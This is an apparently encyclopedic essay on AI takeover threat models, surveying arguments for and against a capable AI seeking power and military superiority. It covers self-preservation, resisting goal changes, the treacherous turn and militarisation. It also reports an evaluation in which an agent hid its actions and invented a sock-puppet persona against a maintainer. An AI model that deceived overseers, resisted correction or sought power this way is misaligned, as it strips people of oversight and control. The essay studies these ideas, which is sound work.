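# Could a powerful AI become dominant by acting alone, and would it seek military superiority?

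## What it would mean for an AI to become dominant

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed this possibility since the mid-twentieth century, and scholars of international relations have recently joined them. Much of the discussion concerns a scenario in which a single, very capable system surpasses all people and rival machines and gains enough power, perhaps including military power, to achieve its goals despite opposition.

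Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described AI dominance in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He said AI systems with goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

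Whether one AI could become dominant involves two separate questions. The first is whether a capable AI would want such a position, and the second is whether it could get there by unilateral action, that is, without the consent or help of the others it affects. A system might have every reason to want power but face rivals it cannot beat, or it might be able to take power but have no use for it. Two critics can therefore both reject the takeover story for almost entirely different reasons.

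### The basic terms

An agent, or optimiser, is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve its goals. A chess program is an agent in a very narrow domain. It compares moves by how much each improves its chance of winning. Saying that it "wants" to win is shorthand for this and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider it a common misconception that an AI must be conscious to be a threat. Training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the AI is conscious.

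A chess program's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to win. Keeping its queen is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because the queen helps it win, so it will sacrifice the queen if that leads to checkmate sooner. Many writers think that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. They call this thesis instrumental convergence, and most arguments that an AI would seek power start from it.

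A misaligned system has goals that its developers did not intend and that people would not endorse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by being pleasant and useful, so it answers questions well and earns money. Although it has no malice towards the sponsor, it later becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more reliably. Developers may also fail even when they state the goal well. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a system for what it does, while why it does it remains largely unknown. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change.

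A more intelligent system might understand what people really meant and still not do it. Bostrom holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis, so a highly intelligent mind could pursue almost any goal. Some philosophers reply that sufficiently intelligent creatures would converge on the same moral insights, but that position is contested, and a mind could recognise such insights without acting on them.

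Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A system that outdid the best physicists, negotiators and generals at their own jobs would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a less capable system, one that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks.

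Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its length matters because projects do not all start at once. A six-month lead is a much larger advantage if takeoff lasts a week than if it lasts five years. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale defines a fast takeoff as one lasting hours to weeks and a slow one as lasting months to years. He expects takeoff to last at least months for systems built like today's language models, because they need lengthy training. Many earlier writers imagined a program that could quickly rewrite itself.

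A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise did not intervene. A singleton may contain a great variety of people and institutions pursuing their own ends. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

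A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. An agent with this advantage could create a singleton but may not have done so. Great ability does not guarantee such an advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, points out that the copies of one AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners around the world use them for different purposes. She adds that new technologies are usually spread among owners in this way. For an AI to dominate, its copies would have to act as a unit.

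The sponsor example shows why the threshold matters. An AI with a decisive advantage can go ahead with the electrodes because any attempt to stop it will fail, while an AI without one may have reason to hide the idea and stay helpful until nobody can resist. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour a treacherous turn. If he is right, a weak system's good conduct is poor evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful.

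### Ruling the world and wrecking it

An AI that killed most of humanity but perished in the same attack would not have had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, because it would never have dominated the world. To cover such cases, Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) introduced the term "major strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to cause a global catastrophe, though not necessarily to rule afterwards. Sotala defines a global catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. The figure is a convention, but a catastrophe of that size can fall far short of domination, since both world wars passed the threshold without producing a ruler of the world.

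The lower bar means that more systems deserve attention. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a blog post introducing the chapter, Sotala argues that an AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent in every respect. It needs only enough of some crucial capability, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. How much it needs depends on the defences at the time. He notes that even human intelligence can be enough in the wrong position, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

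An AI might act before it was sure to win. Sotala considers two AIs that could each reach a decisive advantage given enough time. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of his scenarios, many moderately capable AIs turn against people with little hope of success because each reasons that waiting would reduce its chances further, and they do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. An AI might also not be seeking world power, but only more freedom of action or protection against a stronger machine.

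Even a good argument that no AI could conquer the world does not show that no AI could kill ten million people. People drawn to takeover stories sometimes overlook that evidence an AI could do terrible harm is not by itself evidence that it could rule.

### Having an advantage and using it

Whether an AI could become dominant depends on its rivals' abilities as well as its own, and those rivals may own AI systems that are nearly as good. The entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

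Readers discussing Grace's summary brought up a common historical example, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down an empire of millions. Others objected that imported disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to those victories. Another reader answered that an AI could find human allies too, by advising one faction against another and ending up in charge when the fighting stopped. The exchange leaves the historical question open, but it shows that "acting alone" is not clearly defined, since an AI could draw on a great deal of help from people who never agreed to the result.

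An AI could also have a decisive advantage without being willing to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for some years after 1945, and it did not set out to rule the world. Bostrom suspects that an AI would show less restraint. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he thinks that many of the things that hold people back, including caution about large bets, would not apply to artificial systems. Most people would refuse a gamble with an even chance of doubling everything they own and an even chance of losing it all, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. The gamble leaves expected wealth unchanged (½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1), so an agent that valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity would be indifferent, and would accept if the odds improved at all. That a real AI would value resources in this way is an assumption about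 its goals.

Pimpale includes willingness in the definition. An actor has a decisive advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. A weapon that would kill most of humanity might therefore give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never be willing to use it. He also notes that countries could gain the advantage without a war, through a treaty with strong penalties that gave control of advanced AI to one international project with them in charge. His definition suits a study of what particular governments might do. It is less convenient for an AI whose goals are unknown, because whether the AI could become dominant would then depend on whether it would be willing to, so Bostrom's practice of keeping the two questions separate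 seems better.

### From Good to Bostrom

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage we should have to expect the machines to take control, according to the timeline in Luke Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The argument that later writers took up comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

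That argument is about ability, not domination. A year later, a writer named Cade extended it to politics, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. Cade argued that a nation that built a superhuman machine would want its advice on policy. Restricting the machine's information would make the advice worse, but lifting the restrictions would in effect hand it the government. Any major nation led by such a machine would rise to world domination, so other nations would have to adopt such leadership too or submit, and the process would end in a single supreme authority over the whole Earth.

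The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea in the 1990s. By 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, was warning that unchecked superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and he thought the takeoff might last only days or even hours. According to Pimpale, he also coined the term "pivotal act" for a proposed remedy, in which one well-aligned AI would be used to halt every competing and possibly unsafe project.

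Bostrom called the end state a singleton. In his 2005 essay, he judged it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form one, and he listed a breakthrough in AI among the ways one agency might gain a lead decisive enough to keep others from catching up. In *Superintelligence*, he considered whether one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and, if so, whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton.

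### Why the question has returned

For years only a small circle discussed this. By 2026 governments were discussing it too, mostly as a contest between states. In 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, warn that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself be at the top.

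Some specialists also think that there is little time left. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit in September 2026, and in November he told his Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These numbers are one expert's judgements and are not based on a model or a record of past cases. According to Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he also said that the preceding three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad.

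One of his examples came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that when a human software maintainer resisted an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the agent hid what it had done and invented a second persona to argue its case. The agent was trying to complete a task its evaluators had assigned. The episode is good evidence that a current system may deceive people who stand in its way, but much weaker evidence about whether any system would want to rule them.

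### Where the views part

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to do. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect AI to advance about as quickly and become about as powerful, but think its developers will fail to control it. The replacement doctrine covers a broad range of people who expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, so that no actor comes to dominate the rest.

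That scheme separates people by how powerful they think AI will become and whether they think anyone can control it. It has no obvious place for someone who expects superintelligence to escape control but doubts it would seek to rule. Much of the philosophical argument is about this possibility. Some writers hold that almost any ambitious goal would give a capable agent reason to seek power, including military superiority. Critics reply that a reason to want more power is not a reason to want all of it, or that an agent would usually do better by trading and compromising than by fighting.

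The disputes about means are more technical. They concern how large a lead one project could gain before others caught up, whether the technologies in the takeover scenarios are possible, and whether nuclear-armed states could still retaliate after a first strike. Some argue that most of these questions are irrelevant, because an AI would need no new weapons if people already depended on it to run their affairs.

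## The case that a capable agent would seek power and military superiority

Most writers who expect a capable AI to seek power start with an ordinary goal, not a built-in ambition, and work out what would help an agent achieve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this reasoning in *The basic AI drives* (2008) to argue that systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have several tendencies, including protecting itself and acquiring resources. He called these tendencies drives because he thought they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

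### The chess robot

Omohundro illustrated the drives with a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short conference talk on the paper, he warned that the robot would act like a sociopath obsessed with chess unless its designers were very careful.

Suppose the robot's only goal is to play as many good games as possible, and it currently plays 100 a day. It also understands the world well enough to foresee the effects of actions other than chess moves. If it spends a week improving its software and can then play 200 games a day, it loses 700 games that week and makes them up in the next. After that, it gains 100 games every day, so a robot that expects to run for years has good reason to improve itself.

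A rewrite that made the robot slightly less interested in chess would be disastrous by its own standards, because everything it did afterwards would serve chess less well. That loss could far exceed any gain in speed. The robot therefore has reason to study itself carefully before altering anything, and to stop people from altering its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, gives the example of an owner who wants the robot to play checkers too. The robot would resist because it would foresee fewer games of chess.

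The robot has an even simpler reason to survive, since it plays no chess while it is off. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to friends, although very clever adults still argue fiercely against it. Finally, the robot would seek resources, because space, time, matter and energy are useful for nearly every goal, and more computers would let it play more games. Its goal gives it no reason to care who already owns these resources or who gets hurt when it takes them.

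Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that Omohundro's chess example makes no sense, because a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of possibilities its programmers defined. More computing power would let the program search that space more deeply, but pulling out the plug is not a move in chess, so the program could never find a reason to prevent it. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, including those that beat every grandmaster, but it does not apply to a system whose model of the world includes the plug, the owner and itself. Omohundro's argument needs a system with such a model, and the chess example makes the argument look weaker than it is because machines play chess very well without one.

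He also explained why he expected advanced systems to pursue their goals so single-mindedly. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a preferred city. Starting in Memphis, the traveller pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and ends up in the same place with three dollars less. According to Omohundro, a theorem from economics shows that an agent can avoid such losses only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility. That means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. Competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, but he expected a self-improving AI to look for all of its weaknesses and fix those that didn't take too many resources to fix.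 It would become a consistent maximiser, and it would always have a use for more resources unless its goal could be completely satisfied.

### Bostrom's five goals and their limits

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the instrumental convergence thesis in its usual form. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but people with all sorts of aims file them to stay out of trouble. He thought many intelligent agents would probably pursue five goals in the same way: survival, keeping their final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

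Nothing on the list is sinister in itself, but danger arises when agents with different final goals want the same matter and energy. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, describes three hypothetical superintelligences. One wants paperclips, another wants to keep a single button pressed, and the third wants a flourishing civilisation of happy beings. All three would want to transport matter and energy efficiently.

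Bostrom attached conditions to each item. Survival helps only with goals that extend into the future, and a program with many copies of itself might not mind losing one, so he considered stable goals more fundamental than survival for software. But an agent may sometimes do better by changing its goals. If others can inspect them, adopting promise-keeping as a final goal may win it the trust it needs to make good deals. Intelligence isn't always worth maintaining either. Once a sea squirt larva has permanently attached itself to a suitable rock, it digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom was also less impressed than Omohundro by the argument that inconsistent preferences can be exploited, since an agent that doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by being somewhat inconsistent.

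Bostrom made a bolder claim about resources, arguing that an AI might keep gathering them even after it had enough computers to run on, whereas people usually want less of something once they have plenty. With mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, and collecting them would take less and less effort. An AI that cared only about one small region of space could still use the rest of the universe to work out how best to arrange that region and to defend it. Giving less weight to later years would not necessarily stop an agent from gathering resources. Those it gathered a million years from now would be worth very little to it today, but the effort of gathering them would be discounted by the same factor, leaving the comparison unchanged.

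He even considered an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly and keep acquiring equipment for more tests. Each test would add less certainty than the last, but even a tiny gain would be reason enough to continue as long as using more resources had no downside for the agent and it had no better option. If the AI had even a slight preference for using less electricity, that preference would eventually outweigh the gain from another test, and it would stop.

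Bostrom drew his strongest conclusions about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He warned that an agent facing others of similar power might find nothing left to acquire, or find expansion not worth the resources it would take, and that strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. The argument is therefore stronger for an agent that already dominates the world than for one deciding whether to try, though it still gives the second agent a motive to seek dominance. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi, which would destroy people once it expected to calculate more decimals that way than by cooperating with them. People could threaten its work, and they are also a physical resource.

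### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the concern as an argument with explicit steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to avoid relying on the idea of a perfect maximiser. He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. A chess program does not model these effects, so the objection about its narrow search space does not apply to his argument.

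He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
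| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. | 95% |

Multiplying the numbers gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He described the figures as unstable and subjective, and using low and high values for each premise gave him results from about 1% to about 40%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate today's AI agents. Anyone who regards the first two premises as settled would get roughly 10% from his remaining numbers (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10), without becoming any more pessimistic about how AI systems behave.

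It is easy to miss the link between bad goals and the pursuit of power in this list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument with separate claims that some capable systems will have misaligned goals and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an AI that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but supplies only one during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but it would threaten humanity only if the AI also tried to gain influence or resist correction.

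Carlsmith expected misaligned planners to do such things by default because power is useful almost by definition. An agent with more options is more likely to find one that leads to an outcome it prefers. He illustrated this with an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps around them, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders barricaded themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. Locking it away helped the hiders only by keeping it from the seekers. Carlsmith cautioned that the simulated world was very simple, that it was unclear how much planning the players did, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage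 such behaviour.

One objection is that many intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith answered that most people don't try to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort would probably not be worth it, but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How much power someone seeks depends on how easily they can get it, and on the laws, rivals and scruples that stand in the way. Many of those obstacles might be much lower for a very capable AI. The reply works well for people, but it implies that circumstances can keep an agent with ordinary ambitions harmless.

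Carlsmith took more seriously the possibility that training might produce systems that don't consider plans to gain power, even while they pursue a bad goal. Training would presumably penalise visible attempts to carry out such plans. He wrote that a system like this would be great news for safety, but he doubted that it would be easy to arrange, because the system would fully understand that power would help and would have to keep ignoring that fact. He named this part of the argument as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead.

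Carlsmith's conclusion also doesn't require one AI to rule the world. The fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all misaligned systems, so many of them could disempower humanity without any one dominating the rest. He said he was less concerned than some other writers with very rapid progress or scenarios in which a single actor comes to dominate.

### Yudkowsky and his colleagues

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is far more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. It argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.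 MIRI adds that sufficiently aggressive government policy could still prevent this outcome.

MIRI supports the first part with the history of the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, but engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI expects the resulting systems to surpass people in every capacity, and explicitly includes military ones.

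Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) brought the case to a wide readership in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the book's online supplement, describes a hypothetical AI that bears people no malice but cares about many strange things, perhaps ten thousand, none of which it could best achieve by leaving people alive and free. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect when something that does not care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends.

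They argue that this gives the AI a motive to seek dominance. If some of its preferences can never be fully satisfied, it would rather not share the universe with another superintelligence, because it could achieve less with half the resources than with all of them. Humans who have built one superintelligence can build a second, so the first has an urgent reason to stop them. It does not control the timetable, and the urgency might push it to act before it is ready. In their view, the AI would also prefer fast plans to slow ones, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century, and it would prefer plans that leave few decisions to anyone else.

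This is a better argument than the familiar one that an AI would use people's bodies as raw material. An AI could easily find other matter, and a few billion people might not be an obstacle in themselves, but they would remain a danger as long as they had the computers and knowledge to create a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares also use this argument against the hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Once they had agreed to divide the available resources, none of them would want to share with a newcomer.

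However, these preferences all hold only when other things are equal. An AI may prefer to have no rivals and still judge that removing them would mean giving up too much. The authors think a superintelligence would find ways to remove them while giving up little, so their confidence about its behaviour depends heavily on their estimate of its abilities. They also accept that a smarter-than-human AI could in principle care deeply about people, and claim only that current methods are unlikely to produce one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay posted on the EA Forum, takes an intermediate position. Its author is more optimistic than they are that AIs with alien motives might reliably reject chances to seize power, but is also alarmed at having to depend on this.

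### Why an AI might not hold back

People sometimes have both a motive and an opportunity to take power but do not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked what restrains them and whether the same things would restrain an AI. He used the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a rough comparison. In 1946 the American government offered to hand over its monopoly to an international agency, but Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike. Stalin rejected the American offer.

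Diminishing returns discourage states, as well as individuals, from making large bets. Bostrom notes that a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. If the benefit of territory rises only with its square root, the gamble is worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, compared with 1 for keeping its current territory. A reader in Grace's online discussion of the book suggested that the United States in 1945 would probably have declined even odds of world hegemony and destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk and ambitions for the whole reachable universe might have thought the gamble worthwhile.

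Many people also follow rules that aren't aimed at maximizing anything. Some stop when they have enough, some refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, and some mainly try to live up to a role, such as that of an honourable officer. Uncertainty restrains people further, since even successful revolutions often fail to bring what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might have no such rules and might foresee the consequences of its actions more clearly.

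Conspirators must also worry about one another. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 in which 60 could seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the remaining 15. Anyone who foresees this has good reason to keep the existing rules. A single unified AI would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

The last restraint is the harm that conquest would do. Conquering the world with the atomic bombs of the 1940s would have meant killing enormous numbers of people. A state that could disarm all the others without hurting anyone would find conquest much more tempting, and so might an AI with a comparable lead.

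Bostrom says only that these restraints *need not* apply to an artificial agent, which shows that an unrestrained AI is possible but not how likely it is. Developers choose what to reward, and an AI that has learned to stop at "enough" would have one of these restraints. His point about conspirators also assumes that all copies of an AI share exactly the same goals. If they do not, a plan to seize power could fail among machines much as it does among people. The further ahead an agent is, the less it has to give up to get its way. This is the most convincing of the five arguments because it applies whatever the AI's character.

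### From power to arms

An agent might gain power without weapons, by becoming rich, popular or indispensable. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018) that it would seek military power too. In their view, an AI that aims at its own long-term existence, or has unbounded goals that affect the whole surface of the Earth, will also aim to prevail over its actual and possible rivals, and will therefore want whatever means it needs to win.

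They define militarisation broadly, as the creation of any instrument that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation, together with a strategic posture designed for victory in a contest over the world. The idea comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who treated war as a way of achieving political aims by force. On this view, war is defined by its effect on the opponent's will or existence, and tanks and casualties are incidental. Propaganda and cyberattacks therefore count as instruments of war. If an AI disarmed a nuclear power without hurting anyone, that country would still regard this as an act of war.

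Turchin and Denkenberger think earlier writers neglected the subject because they assumed the first superintelligence would be so much stronger than everyone else that it could win with hardly any force. But if takeoff is slow, the AI will face rivals of similar strength and will have to invest more in destructive weapons. A slow takeoff therefore strengthens the case that an AI would seek military superiority, even though many people find the prospect of one reassuring.

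They name five kinds of rival. An AI's creators can switch it off. States hold more power than anyone else now, and because they are adopting AI, the gap between them and a new AI may be small. Other AI projects might produce a competitor, as might the AI's own creators if they started a second copy with different goals. Other advanced AIs may already exist. The AI may also have to allow for rivals that have not appeared yet, including alien ones.

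To show how close a race could be, they suppose that 1,000 teams succeed at random times during one year. The first two successes would then be about eight hours apart. They acknowledge that this number is only an illustration, since most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence. But close finishes do occur. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents within hours of each other.

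Weapons could be useful to an AI that never planned to fight. States keep armed forces partly to improve their bargaining position, and several AIs might build up arsenals for the same reason. Each build-up would give the others a reason to respond. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI could use the threat of a catastrophe to make others give way.

They believe all this applies to benevolent AI too. An AI that wanted to protect everyone from dangerous machines would have to be able to reach everyone, including people whose governments objected. If its success were in doubt, it might calculate that sacrificing some lives would save many more. The authors compare this to the history of communism, in which millions died for a better society that never arrived. Two benevolent AIs might even arm against each other. If each could prove it shared the other's goals, they could merge or one could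 switch itself off, but either might suspect the other of faking the proof.

An AI would not have to be a maximiser to seek military superiority. One with other motives would either lose to more warlike competitors or adopt military goals for as long as the contest lasted. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that it might never give those goals up. The Soviet Union claimed to exist for the benefit of workers but spent a huge share of its resources on arms, and an AI could likewise keep preparing for enemies that might exist somewhere.

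Unlike the usual takeover story, their account has AI gaining power with its owners' help. An AI that rebels early has to fight its creators as well as everyone else, so they expect projects in which people and AI seek power together to outpace the others. They also expect armed forces to run many of these projects. The AI might turn on its owners later, but until then it would hardly be acting alone.

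### How far the military argument reaches

The condition about unbounded goals excludes many possible systems. An AI whose only goal is to schedule one hospital's operations for the next year has no reason to confront anyone's army. Bostrom argued that even an AI concerned only with a small region could use distant resources to protect it, but he was describing a singleton that could expand with little effort. An AI surrounded by armed states would have to weigh a little extra security against the danger of provoking them, and an agent with modest goals would often do better not to expand.

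Turchin and Denkenberger instead disregard modest systems, on the grounds that an AI that doesn't aim for world domination would probably have little effect on global events. Limiting their thesis to AIs that do have this aim makes it easier to defend but less informative, since such AIs would unsurprisingly want the means to achieve it. Their claim about influence also seems wrong, because an AI could transform the world economy without wanting to rule anyone.

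The rest of the argument depends largely on its definition of militarisation. The definition comes just after a mention of computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that an AI would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because doing so would make it highly visible. Under the definition, an AI that won the world over with propaganda would have militarised even if it owned no weapons. An advertising agency also changes people's wills without negotiating with them, and it falls outside the definition only because it does not have a posture aimed at world victory. The behaviour therefore counts as military because of its aim more than its instruments. The argument gives good grounds to expect that an AI with worldwide ambitions would want some means of overcoming resistance, but much weaker grounds to expect that it would want stronger armed forces than everyone else.

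Christiano raised a related doubt in 2014, in a comment on Grace's summary. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He also thought others were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with taking the world's resources. This gives a rich AI reason to be cautious about aggression and to want protection, though protection may take far less strength than conquest.

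An agent can be safe from a stronger rival if the rival expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. Suppose the rival values what it could seize at 100 and has a 60% chance of success, but would lose 70 to retaliation whether or not it succeeded. The attack's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 70 = −10, so the rival does better to leave the agent alone. Omohundro allowed that an agent might make such a threat believable by deliberately changing its own goals so that it valued retaliation for its own sake, and then letting its opponents see the change. They would know that it would strike back even if doing so harmed it greatly.

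Deterrence has weaknesses that could still make superiority attractive. It works only while rivals know about the threat, care about the losses and cannot prevent the retaliation. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a cold war between AIs as only partly stable, because accidents and near misses happen and each side keeps hoping to win. An agent also cannot deter a rival that does not exist yet, which is the kind that most worries the AI imagined by Yudkowsky and Soares. Preventing anyone from ever building a competitor would require lasting control over what other people do with their computers. An AI with limited goals could accept the risk of a future competitor, as states accept the risk that their neighbours will grow stronger, but one with unlimited goals would have to weigh that risk against the risk of starting a fight it might lose.

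## The case that a drive for total power does not follow

Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith argued informally that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of that claim into a theorem, which inspired several others. The theorem also helped critics, because its assumptions were exact and therefore easier to dispute.

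### A world with four rooms

A small example shows how the theorem works. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a room and stays there forever. If it goes right, it enters a hall, chooses one of three other rooms and stays there forever. Each room gives the robot a fixed reward at every moment. Only the robot's average reward in the long run counts, so its brief visit to the hall makes no difference.

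There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms. The left-hand room gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the right-hand rooms gets it in the other 18. If the rewards are assigned at random, going right is therefore best three times in four. This is because the room with the highest reward is more likely to be on the side with more rooms, not because the robot has a special liking for choice or power.

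Turner and colleagues proved a general result by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes left the better choice, exchanging the left-hand room's reward with that of the best room off the hall makes right better. This pairs each assignment that favours left with a different one that favours right, so left can never be better in a majority of assignments. The result holds whatever numbers one starts with, and also in larger worlds where chance affects what an action leads to. Roughly, an option tends to be better than another if the possibilities it opens include a copy of everything the other opens, with the places renamed.

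They measure the power of a position *s* by how well an agent could do from there, taking an average over the goals it might have:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent has no influence over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step from now compared with the same reward now. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each room's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the left-hand room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

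The agent's preference depends on how patient it is. An agent with a γ of zero would consider only its next reward, so it would compare the left-hand room with the hall itself and be equally likely to prefer either.

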